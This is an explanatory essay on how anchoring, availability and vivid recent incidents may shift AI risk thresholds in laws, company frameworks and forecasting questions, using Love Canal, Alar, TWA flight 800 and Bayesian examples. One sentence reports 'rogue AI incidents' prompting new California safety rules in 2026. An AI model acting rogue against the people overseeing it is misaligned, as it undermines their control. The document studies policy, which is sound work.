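# Anchoring and vivid recent cases in the setting of AI risk thresholds

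## What AI risk thresholds are and how a recent case could shift them

In AI governance, a threshold is a stated value or condition that triggers a legal duty, a safeguard or a decision about releasing a model, or that settles a forecasting question. Legislators write thresholds into AI laws, and companies write them into safety frameworks, their published rules for testing their most capable models and adding safeguards. Forecasters need them so that a question about AI disasters has a definite answer. Many thresholds contain round numbers, such as 50 deaths, a billion dollars of damage or 10^26 computing operations, and it is often hard to see why the number isn't half as large or ten times larger.

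Recent, memorable incidents may influence where AI risk thresholds are set. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people's estimates can shift towards a number they have just seen, and that events that come easily to mind can seem more common than they are. If these effects influence the people who write AI rules, the rules may partly reflect whatever was in the news at the time. How that could happen depends on the kind of threshold.

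### Four kinds of threshold, and the forecaster's version

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can forecast this number early and measure it easily, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous the finished model is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

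A capability threshold uses what a model can do as a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body of large AI developers, describes one that recurs with small variations across company frameworks: whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. This threshold uses the word "significantly" where others would use a number.

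Harm thresholds count deaths, injuries or financial damage. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive's copy of a Californian law on advanced AI models, sets one at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These figures are part of the law's definition of "catastrophic risk". Large developers must publish a plan for handling such risks, so the threshold matters before anyone is harmed. The law specifies no probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

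A risk threshold adds the missing probability by limiting how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits of this kind at AI companies in 2024 and took their examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues prefer this kind of threshold in principle because it refers directly to what people care about, but they thought estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They suggest instead choosing the tolerable risk first, then tracing the routes by which a model could cause harm, and setting the capability threshold where the risk would otherwise exceed the limit.

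In forecasting, the equivalent of a threshold is the resolution criterion, the condition that decides whether the answer to a question is yes or no. Metaculus, a site where forecasters assign probabilities to future events, specifies its questions carefully so that everyone knows beforehand which outcomes count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey in which AI experts, practised forecasters and the public were asked, for example, whether an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050.

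That criterion has almost the same count of people as SB 53, but its damage figure is a hundred times larger. A threshold set at a number of deaths or a dollar amount implies a rate of exchange between the two, and these rates vary widely. SB 53 equates one person killed or seriously injured with $20 million, while the forecasting survey equates one death with $2 billion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of expert opinion, gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as examples of catastrophic harm, which comes to $100,000 a death. The rates may be unintended, and the thresholds serve different purposes, but it is still hard to believe that the figures come from one shared method of valuing harm.

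There may be no agreed method for setting AI risk thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds. The experts generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, but reached no consensus on what would justify a particular one. Without that consensus, a number from another source, such as a recent case, could influence where a threshold is set.

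### Anchoring and availability

Anchoring is the pull of a numerical judgment towards a number the person saw beforehand (the anchor), beyond what the information in that number justifies. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated this with a wheel of fortune. People who saw it stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25% for the share of United Nations members that were African countries, while people who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%. The wheel carried no information about Africa, so the whole gap was due to anchoring. But the loss in a real incident does carry information, so some movement towards it may be sensible.

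Availability means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman describe two examples, neither of which supplies a figure for the risk. In *Availability* (1973), a driver who passes an overturned car thinks for a while that an accident is more likely. In a later paper, they add that watching a house burn probably affects a person's sense of the danger more than reading about a fire in the local paper.

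Anchoring and the effect of vividness can occur separately, but people often conflate them because a famous incident tends to bring both a number and a set of pictures. For example, a loss in an insurer's accounts could act as an anchor even if nobody pictures the incident, and footage of a machine injuring somebody could make such injuries seem likely without supplying a number. When a capability threshold is written entirely in words, there is no obvious number for a dollar figure to shift, but a vivid case could still influence whether a reader thinks a model's help to an attacker is "significant".

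### One invented incident, four possible changes

Suppose an AI agent schedules the cranes and lorries at several large ports. It installs a faulty update, and the ports shut down for six days. Nobody dies. Pictures of queueing ships lead the news all week, and newspapers report a loss of $1.4 billion. About $100 million of that is spoiled cargo, and the rest is business lost to the delay. The law in this invented country has a harm threshold of $1 billion in property damage, and it covers only cyberattacks and weapons.

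The incident could change the level of a threshold. Officials happen to be drafting a separate rule on which losses a developer must report, and before the ports closed they were leaning towards $500 million. They now settle on $1 billion. If the $1.4 billion in the headlines drew them upwards, that is anchoring, and it has made the rule laxer: a loss of $700 million no longer needs a report. The pictures of the ships may push the same officials the other way. If stoppages now seem likely, they will presumably want to hear about smaller ones. So anchoring and availability could pull a single threshold in opposite directions, and an observer who saw only the final figure might notice very little. (This is an inference from the definitions. Tversky and Kahneman did not study the writing of rules.)

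A recent case could also change which losses count toward the threshold. Under the current wording only property damage counts, so the ports' losses come to $100 million, a tenth of the threshold. A legislature that finds this absurd could decide to count all economic loss, which would make the rule much stricter even though the figure stayed at $1 billion. Both the numbers and the kinds of loss counted can change during drafting, as they did in California's SB 53. Between an earlier draft, given in a California State Assembly analysis, and the final law, the number of people fell from 100 to 50, and "damage to rights in money or property" became damage to, or loss of, property.

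Forecasters also argue over which losses count as damage. A reader of *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post comparing forecasting questions, asked whether damage would include the roughly $1 trillion effect on the technology sector from the sudden popularity of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The post's author replied that most of the questions explicitly excluded such losses, but two did not. Judged on the dollar figure alone, the market's reaction to a popular product would have passed a trillion-dollar disaster threshold.

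The port stoppage was also an accident, and the invented law covers attacks and weapons. Legislators might add malfunctions to the list, which would change the kinds of harm the threshold covers but not its number or unit. A real forecasting question changed in a similar way, though its definition became narrower. *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, a LessWrong discussion, began with a draft about an event "precipitated by AI" that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One reply asked how much AI a system like Boeing's MCAS, an automated flight-control system that people blamed for more than 100 deaths, would need before a similar tragedy counted. The version later posted on Metaculus has the same two harm figures but covers an event "precipitated by AI malfunction". Whether the Boeing example prompted the extra word is unknown, but a well-known case could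 plausibly expose a gap in a definition without changing its numbers.

Finally, the threshold's wording might stay the same while people change their minds about whether an event has crossed it. After a week of headlines about a billion-dollar AI disaster, many readers would assume that what happened at the ports met the legal definition. It did not, because it caused too little property damage and was the wrong kind of event.

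In a survey that closed just before 12 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The case was about as salient as it could have been for that question, but the models were already public, so the Institute ruled that the directive did not meet the criterion. Some respondents in the same survey had been less strict about a more loosely worded threshold. They took Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached the dangerous-capability threshold. That may have been reasonable, since a developer knows things about its model that outsiders don't, but they were inferring this from a company's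 behaviour and had no agreed criterion to check it against.

### When a change is a distortion

A distortion is a shift in a threshold that is larger or smaller than the evidence in a case justifies. Incidents are evidence, so a change after one is not necessarily a distortion. Tversky and Kahneman describe availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, as a generally valid clue to frequency, because frequent events are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as drama or recency, makes an example easy to recall.

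A made-up example shows how much one accident should change an estimate. Before the ports closed, officials thought the yearly chance of a billion-dollar AI accident was equally likely to be 10% or 50%, so they estimated a 30% chance for the coming year. An accident then happened within that year. This was five times as probable if the yearly chance was 50% as if it was 10%, so by Bayes' rule the odds move from even to five to one in favor of 50%. The estimate for the following year becomes 5/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10%, or about 43%. A rise from 30% to 43% is justified by the one case. Jumping to 80% would mean the case had distorted officials' judgment, and staying at 30% because "it was only one incident" would also be a mistake.

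Vivid cases can produce too little concern as well as too much. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Robert Kates of people who managed land on flood plains. These managers seemed to treat the losses from recent floods as the most they should worry about. Similarly, a country that has lived through a $1.4 billion port stoppage may prepare well for another one but never consider one costing $50 billion.

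A new estimate of likelihood, even a correct one, is not a reason to move every threshold. If an airliner part turns out to fail more often than engineers thought, the part no longer meets the limit of one in a billion, but the limit can stay where it is. Compute and capability thresholds are different because they are proxies for risk. If a model well below such a threshold causes serious harm, the threshold was badly placed and it is sensible to move it. Harm thresholds are harder to judge. Officials can learn something from the cost of the port stoppage about how likely such losses are, and perhaps about how well insurers absorb them. They can learn much less from it about how large a loss should be before the law applies.

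Moving thresholds too readily weakens a safeguard. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, and that a limit fixed in advance guards against this. Yet a limit that nobody may revise will become outdated. SB 53 tries to address both problems by requiring large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law also requires a yearly review of some of its own definitions, including the one that contains its compute threshold, but not of its harm figures.

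There are three competing views of why AI risk thresholds have changed. The first is that vivid recent cases distort thresholds, because the people who set them give a memorable incident, or the figure attached to it, more weight than it deserves. The second is that changing a threshold after an incident is mostly learning, because the incident revealed something about the risk that the old threshold did not account for. The third is that incidents matter little, and people mostly copy the numbers from earlier rules or fit them to the size of the latest models.

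## The view that vivid recent cases distort thresholds

There is no record of yearly deaths from AI disasters over the past fifty years, so people drafting AI laws have to judge what is likely from the examples they can think of, which are mostly the ones that made the news. According to the distortion view, this is how a memorable incident gains too much influence over a threshold. The psychologists and legal scholars who argued for this view mostly wrote about floods, chemicals and plane crashes, often before any AI threshold existed.

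### How people judge what kills them

Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 experiments on availability tested judgments about mundane things, such as word frequency, rather than disasters. In a well-known experiment that Yudkowsky describes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), they asked whether an English word of three or more letters is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people chose the first letter. R is more common in third place, but words like "rope" come to mind much more easily than words like "park".

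*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well people judge the frequency of causes of death, which can be checked against official statistics. The 41 causes ranged from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to heart disease, which killed more than 700,000 Americans a year. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters judged which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more Americans, and how many times more. The researchers regarded the League members as especially well-informed citizens.

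Some of the errors were very large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. The students' average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes did. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many. Fewer than a third of either group knew that suicide was more common than homicide. Overall, the League members picked the right cause 77% of the time and the students 71%.

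A later experiment asked another 74 people to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause directly. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, which could happen without any influence from the news. But their estimates for tornadoes, floods, homicide and car accidents were also high compared with those for equally common causes, while their estimates for asthma, diabetes, strokes and heart disease were low. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspaper coverage contributed, so they counted the deaths reported in 184 days of the local daily. Homicides appeared almost ten times as often as suicides and took up 15 times as much space. Diabetes and breast cancer deaths did not appear at all. The more often the paper reported a cause of death, the more people tended to overestimate it, with a correlation of a little under 0.6.

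Warning people about the problem did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked new participants to improve on some of the worst answers from the first experiment. Those who first read an explanation of how publicity and memorable cases cause errors improved 54% of the answers, and those who read no explanation improved 52%. If regulators are similar, adding a paragraph about cognitive bias to the committee papers won't help much.

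A vivid danger may also stop people from paying attention to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report an experiment on how much people would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description of the cancer was vivid, people offered about the same amount even though the risk varied tenfold. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that public opinion can help to set a risk threshold for AI. People who are equally frightened by a chance of one in 100,000 and one in a million can't offer much guidance on which of the two should be the limit. (The extension to AI is an inference.)

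### From a frightened neighbourhood to a federal law

Mistaken beliefs about a risk don't automatically become law, so the distortion view needs an account of how they could. The best-known account comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) defines an availability cascade as a chain reaction in which people's statements about a danger make it seem more and more plausible to others.

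The process usually starts with an event that gets attention. A few people say that the danger is serious. Others, who have no information of their own, reasonably take these statements as evidence and believe them. A third group has doubts but keeps quiet or agrees out loud, because questioning a danger to children looks callous. A newcomer can't tell who is sincere, hears what sounds like unanimous alarm, and becomes alarmed too. Each new statement makes the danger easier to recall, while doubts become harder to find, so the next person is more likely to join in. Activists, companies and politicians sometimes start this process on purpose. Eventually officials respond with a law, which can remain in force long after the alarm has faded.

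Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses went up on or around it. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed, and newspapers soon printed stories about black sludge and burnt children. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, which the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said were not threatening.

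In June 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs read the stories, started a petition and went door to door. That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, told residents to stay out of their basements, and proposed temporarily moving 25 pregnant women and small children. Other residents wanted to know why their health mattered less. By the end of the month, President Carter had declared an emergency and the state's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, had agreed to relocate 239 families.

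Scientists who re-examined the evidence began to say that the danger was overblown, and the governor toned down his statements, but fear kept growing. In 1980 someone leaked a study that reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page before the EPA had reviewed it. An expert panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but hardly anyone noticed. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage. The next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

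Kuran and Sunstein argue that the money would have saved far more lives if governments had spent it on, say, better diets. They say it remains unproven that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone, and they cite a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples that found no evidence of contamination. They concede that the EPA was already drafting a waste law before the 1978 headlines, but they think the publicity was crucial to getting it passed.

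Later researchers were less sure that the site was harmless. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, call it seriously contaminated. They followed 6,181 former residents and identified 725 deaths between 1979 and 1996. Overall mortality did not differ detectably from the state's or the county's, which fits Kuran and Sunstein's account, but one reported ratio was 39% above the state's. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, found higher ratios for some cancers. With only 304 cancer diagnoses in total, it is hard to separate a modest effect of the chemicals from chance or from other differences between the residents and the rest of the state.

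People also disagree about what Congress was reacting to. *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (Clapp, 2009) says that Love Canal and similar cases in other contaminated communities prompted the hearings that led to Superfund. If that's right, legislators had seen something closer to a pattern, and Love Canal was its most famous example.

Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases because the cases illustrate their theory well, so the cases can't show how often a cascade is behind a law or how much it typically changes one. They say that nothing in their argument depends on the particular cases, which is fair enough for a theory about how cascades work. In a footnote, they admit that they exploited their readers' own reliance on availability by opening with a dramatic story.

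### Harms that nobody remembers

The vivid cases discussed so far made people too worried. Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, was more concerned that people could underestimate global catastrophes, just as Kates's flood-plain managers underestimated floods by expecting nothing worse than recent ones. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody can remember an example. The closest event may be a volcanic eruption around 75,000 years ago, long before writing, that possibly left only a few thousand people alive.

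Protection against small harms can make this worse. Yudkowsky cites work by the geographers Burton, Kates and White on dams and levees, which make floods rarer. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the floods that still occur cause so much more damage that the yearly average rises. Similarly, if safeguards stop most minor AI incidents, legislators may see little reason to keep thresholds strict, even though a rare failure would be as bad as ever. This is speculation, but if it is right, a few years without incidents could distort a threshold as easily as a vivid recent case.

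Kuran and Sunstein note that the social pressures that drive cascades can also dampen concern about a serious danger, when the people who worry about it expect others to treat them as fanatics. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) points out that people who neglect probabilities sometimes treat a risk as nonexistent even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial.

A single incident can therefore leave rules too strict about one risk and too lax about another. Yudkowsky's example is the American ban on box-cutters aboard planes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought people had learned to prevent that particular attack but had missed the wider lesson of preparing for attacks nobody had anticipated. An AI law with a low threshold for cyberattacks and none for accidents would have the same fault.

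### The argument applied to AI thresholds

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that availability could raise or lower people's estimates of AI risk. Somebody who has just watched a film about killer robots may overrate the danger, while somebody who repeatedly sees advertising about a product's safety may underrate it. They also worry that developers will set safety goals around a product's most obvious harms and never address the others. Their paper is a literature review that proposes experiments on AI risk without running any.

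In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) examine the risk assessments that companies carry out before using AI. Staff commonly score each risk for likelihood and impact, largely by intuition, and Murphy and Matthews say that recent or memorable incidents influence those scores too much. They base this claim on older research on judgment and do not test it on AI assessments. Their own paper opens with several memorable failures, including a trading algorithm that cost Knight Capital $440 million in an hour.

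None of this work measures whether a vivid case has moved an AI threshold. The case for thinking that it happens has to combine several claims, and they differ a lot in how well anyone has tested them:

1. News coverage gives dramatic harms more attention than their frequency warrants. *Tested for causes of death; inferred for AI incidents.*
2. People judge how likely a harm is partly by how easily they can recall examples, so they overestimate the kinds of harm that dominate the news and underestimate the rest. *Tested, with conflicting results.*
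3. The people who set AI thresholds make this mistake themselves, or give way to a public that makes it. *Inferred, mostly from histories like Love Canal.*
4. Beliefs about how likely a harm is affect the number or the wording that they choose. *Inferred.*
5. Nobody corrects the mistake before the threshold takes effect. *Inferred.*
6. Therefore AI thresholds move further after a vivid case than the evidence justifies, and they remain too lax for harms that have no vivid case. *The conclusion.*

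The closest to a direct test comes from research on negligence. Yudkowsky describes a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that had decided not to hire a drawbridge watcher. Participants had to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known when it decided, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Another group learned that a flood had then happened, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Telling people to ignore hindsight made no real difference, as 56% still found the city negligent.

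This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once it has happened, rather than availability. Still, the threshold was 10% for everybody, and knowing about one incident changed how many people thought the risk had exceeded it. A regulator deciding after an accident whether a developer should have foreseen it is in much the same position. The experiment is less relevant to a legislator setting the threshold in the first place.

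### Does the bias replicate?

The main objection to the psychology is that ease of recall is usually a good guide to frequency, which Tversky and Kahneman themselves accepted. Even in the 1978 study, average estimates of deaths correlated at about 0.9 with the true figures on a logarithmic scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned against reading too much into this, because the causes of death differed in frequency by a factor of almost a million, so a person who knows only that cancer kills more people than botulism will get a high correlation.

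More seriously, the famous result has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles for studies that had repeated the 1978 work. Only two studies, a German one by Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) and a Swiss one from 2012, had measured both people's estimates and media coverage. Pachur sorted the causes of death into dramatic ones, such as tornadoes and homicide, and undramatic ones, such as diabetes, and compared each cause's true rank with its rank in the media and in people's estimates.

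The media exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three studies, but people's estimates did so only in the 1978 study. Pachur used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. The 1978 estimates were about eight times more probable if people overestimate dramatic deaths than if they don't. The estimates in each of the two later studies were between four and five times more probable if people don't, and the three studies combined favored no bias by about seven to one. Most of the other studies Pachur found, which had collected estimates without measuring media coverage, also showed no such bias. In 2008 Yudkowsky assured sceptical readers that researchers had already tried the obvious variations on experiments like these and found the results robust, which now looks too confident for this experiment.

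The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Pachur concludes that people rely on examples they remember, but discount the ones they know only from the media. This is more reassuring for judgments about strokes and car accidents than for judgments about AI disasters, because hardly anyone has a friend or relative who has died in an AI disaster. Without such examples, people might discount the news and admit that they don't know, or they might rely on the news because they have nothing else. The studies of common causes of death can't show which they would do.

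Pachur's results also concern estimates of frequency, and he says the media may still influence how worried people are and which issues get political attention. He compared ranks, which can miss errors that leave the order unchanged. His results therefore cast doubt on the claim that people overestimate whatever is on the news, but not on the claim that news coverage affects what legislators feel they must act on.

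### From individual judgments to official numbers

The weakest part of the argument is the step from people in experiments to committees and legislatures. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue only briefly that governments also neglect probabilities, because people run them and write their laws, and because they respond to public pressure. But procedures can correct individual errors, as bookkeeping catches many of accountants' mistakes. A legislature has staff, hearings, lobbyists on both sides and usually several months for alarm to subside. Whether these correct a bias or pass it on is an empirical question, and answering it requires counting the occasions when officials did not overreact as well as those when they did.

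A committee may not correct its members' errors when those errors share a cause. If nine officials each guess the yearly chance of an AI disaster and their errors are unrelated, averaging the guesses removes most of the error. But suppose all nine watched the same footage last week, and it raised every guess by ten percentage points. The average will then be ten points too high. Kuran and Sunstein make a similar point about juries, whose members all hear the same request for damages from the plaintiff.

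Officials could also set a distorted threshold without misjudging the risk. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA reviewed the evidence and put the risk at one in 111,000. By then shops had taken apples off the shelves and schools had banned them from lunchrooms. The manufacturer agreed to stop selling Alar in the United States. Although it had rejected the group's estimate, the EPA announced that it would seek changes to make suspected carcinogens easier to ban, which would lower its threshold for acting. Some scientists still defended the case against Alar years later.

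Murphy and Matthews note that a high risk score can delay a company's product or require expensive safeguards, so its teams have reasons to score risks low. If this has already made the company's thresholds too lax, a frightening incident could bring them closer to where they should be, even if staff are reacting more to the headlines than to the evidence.

Public fear is also a better explanation for why a legislature acts than for why it chooses a particular figure. Fear might push a harm threshold down from 100 deaths to 50, but it could equally explain a cut to 75 or 40, and ordinary bargaining between legislators and industry could produce any of these figures.

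## The view that changing a threshold after an incident is learning

People who hold the learning view see most changes to thresholds after incidents as corrections, because each incident is evidence of how often such incidents happen. They can accept everything psychologists have found about vivid cases and still think a regulator makes a worse mistake by ignoring an accident for fear of overreacting than by overreacting to it.

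The shortage of past AI disasters is a good reason to take each example seriously, even if, as the distortion view holds, it also makes people lean on whatever example comes to mind. When there are almost no records, a new accident is a large part of everything known, whereas it would add little to a century of records.

### How much one incident should change an estimate

The earlier example of the ports allowed only two possible accident rates, 10% and 50%. In practice the rate could be anything, and statisticians often handle this with the gamma-Poisson model. The Poisson part assumes that incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, so a year may have none, one or several. The gamma part is a curve that shows how plausible each rate is. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, determine the curve, and they work like a past record of *a* incidents in *b* years, even if that record is partly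 imaginary. The best estimate of the rate is *a*/*b* incidents per year.

The gamma curve gives a rate λ a plausibility proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The probability of n incidents in the next t years is proportional to λ^n × e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two, as Bayes' rule requires, gives λ^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ). This is another gamma curve, with a + n incidents in b + t years, so updating an estimate only requires addition.

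Suppose officials start with a belief worth one incident in ten years, or 0.10 a year. An incident in the next year makes it two in eleven years, and the estimate rises to 2/11, or 0.18. Four quiet years then lower it to 2/15, or 0.13. Officials with a weaker or stronger initial belief should react very differently to the same events:

| Initial belief is worth | Estimate at the start | After one incident in the next year | After four more quiet years |
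|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 incidents in 1 year | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 1 incident in 10 years | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 10 incidents in 100 years | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A jump from 0.10 to 0.55 is correct for people who knew almost nothing beforehand, even though it looks like an overreaction. It is debatable which row AI regulators belong in. They have little direct experience of the newest systems, but they have presumably learned something from decades of accidents with older software.

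A change in the estimated rate of incidents can turn a bad rule into a good one. Suppose each incident costs $1 billion and yearly audits of developers would prevent half of them. The audits would save an average of $50 million a year at the initial estimate, $91 million just after the incident and $67 million after the four quiet years. If they cost $60 million a year, officials should reject them before the incident, adopt them afterwards and still keep them four years later, even though a critic who looked only at the timing would call the adoption a panic.

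### A test for justified change

The arithmetic suggests a way to tell learning from distortion. A justified change is about as large as the evidence from the incident warrants, given what people already knew, and it fades only as fast as quiet years warrant. In the example, the estimate takes nine quiet years to return to 0.10, so officials who lose interest after two are forgetting rather than learning. If they keep an emergency rule for twenty years, they need another reason, such as evidence that the rule is preventing incidents.

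People who are learning also respond to near misses that got no publicity. An AI agent that almost shuts down a port, and fails only because an engineer happens to be watching, reveals nearly as much about the danger as one that succeeds. If officials change thresholds only after televised incidents, they are probably responding partly to the publicity.

No study has applied this test to AI thresholds. Among older safety rules, those for aircraft fuel tanks have one of the best-documented histories.

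### The rule that followed TWA flight 800

On 17 July 1996, TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded shortly after leaving New York. The crash killed 230 people, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety*. Investigators concluded that the centre fuel tank contained flammable vapour, but they never found out what ignited it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took twelve years to produce its main response. The rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), covers fuel tanks in the fuselage that are often nearly empty in flight. The FAA estimated that the vapour in heated tanks of this type was explosive 12% to 24% of the time. The rule limits this to an average of 3% across a fleet, and sets a separate 3% limit for warm days. Manufacturers can meet the limits by feeding nitrogen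 into the tank to displace the oxygen.

The FAA based this threshold on more than one crash. It counted 18 aircraft that fuel tank explosions had damaged or destroyed since 1960, and initially estimated one accident per 60 million flight hours for aircraft with heated centre tanks. Most of the airlines and manufacturers that objected preferred one per 140 million, because there had been three accidents in 430 million hours. Boeing proposed one per 100 million, and the FAA agreed. It reasoned that many of the 430 million hours came after the safety measures that followed TWA 800, so the accident rate partly reflected those measures. AI thresholds would have the same problem, because having few incidents in the years after a new safeguard doesn't show how many there would have been without it.

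Three accidents are too few to establish the rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, they are consistent with anything from about one accident per 50 million flight hours to one per 700 million. But even the lowest of these rates is above the long-standing limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour. The agency kept that limit and changed the method of meeting it, by adding a limit on flammable vapour to the existing rules against sparks.

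Airbus replied that the measures taken since 1996 had already brought the risk down to about one in a billion. The FAA disagreed, mainly because of near misses. By then, manufacturers had reviewed their designs to find every possible source of ignition, but people kept finding more. A Boeing 777 flew for over 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited the vapour. A fuel pump built to the strictest new standard produced an ignition source during a test. A badly fitted screw in some Airbus pumps could have come loose and caused a spark.

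None of these faults caused an explosion, but because of them the agency assumed that the earlier measures would prevent only half of future explosions. Airbus suggested 75% to 90%, and an airline association suggested 90%. They pointed out that at those figures the rule's benefits would no longer justify its cost.

The rule does well on the test, though the FAA was defending its own decision and was unlikely to admit that it had panicked. The crash may well be why this danger got years of research, since fuel tanks had been exploding for decades. The research also made the nitrogen systems far cheaper than people had expected, which would have been a reason for a stricter rule even if nobody had learned anything new about the risk. The agency also worried that the public would at first mistake the next explosion for terrorism and that this would disrupt flights, which is a real harm but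 one caused by fear rather than by the tanks themselves.

### Attention without information

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland applies the term "focusing events" to sudden disasters, such as earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, that draw attention to a public problem and often lead people to demand solutions. Such an event can improve a rule even if it reveals nothing new, because officials may finally act on evidence they already had.

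They may also act on no evidence. Reiners (2007) notes in *Review of Lessons of Disaster* that Birkland's later work distinguishes policy learning from mere policy change. The attacks of 11 September 2001 illustrate the difference. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks added little information about the risk of terrorism, which specialists had been considering for some time. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had also coped reasonably well. Congress nevertheless moved the federal emergency agency into a new Department of Homeland Security. In Birkland's view, the new emphasis on terrorism then significantly weakened the country's ability to handle natural disasters. If that is right, the reorganisation was much larger than the evidence about emergency management justified.

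After natural disasters, the reaction is often too brief. Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster*, says that rebuilding is the best time to protect a town against the next flood or earthquake, but that residents and local officials are then busy with relief and soon move on. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the main federal programme for reducing future damage spent less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. A later study that Birkland cites found that every dollar spent on such protection yields four dollars in benefits.

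AI policy may have had its own focusing event in 2026. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies in September to draft new AI safety rules amid alarm over rogue AI incidents. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch". The incidents may have shown that the veto was a mistake, or they may only have made a popular idea easier to adopt. It would help to know how likely Newsom thought such incidents were when he vetoed the bill in 2024. If he already expected them, their occurrence gave him little reason to change course.

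### What homeowners do after a flood

Governments revise thresholds too rarely for anyone to measure how long a reaction lasts. Flood insurance is much easier to study, because American homeowners decide every year whether to buy it. The federal government sets the premiums and does not raise a home's premium because the home has flooded, so a rise in purchases after a flood mostly reflects a change in what people believe. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) studied 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007 and measured how the number of policies per person changed in each flooded community, relative to the year before the flood and after allowing for trends in its state.

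Purchases did not change noticeably in the years before a flood. They rose by 8% in the year of the flood, and the increase peaked at 9% a year later. It then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero.

It is hard to say whether 9% is too much. In a county with eight floods in 50 years, roughly the typical rate in the data, a flood the next year raises the estimated yearly chance from 8/50 (16%) to 9/51 (just under 18%). It is unclear how much more insurance people should buy as a result.

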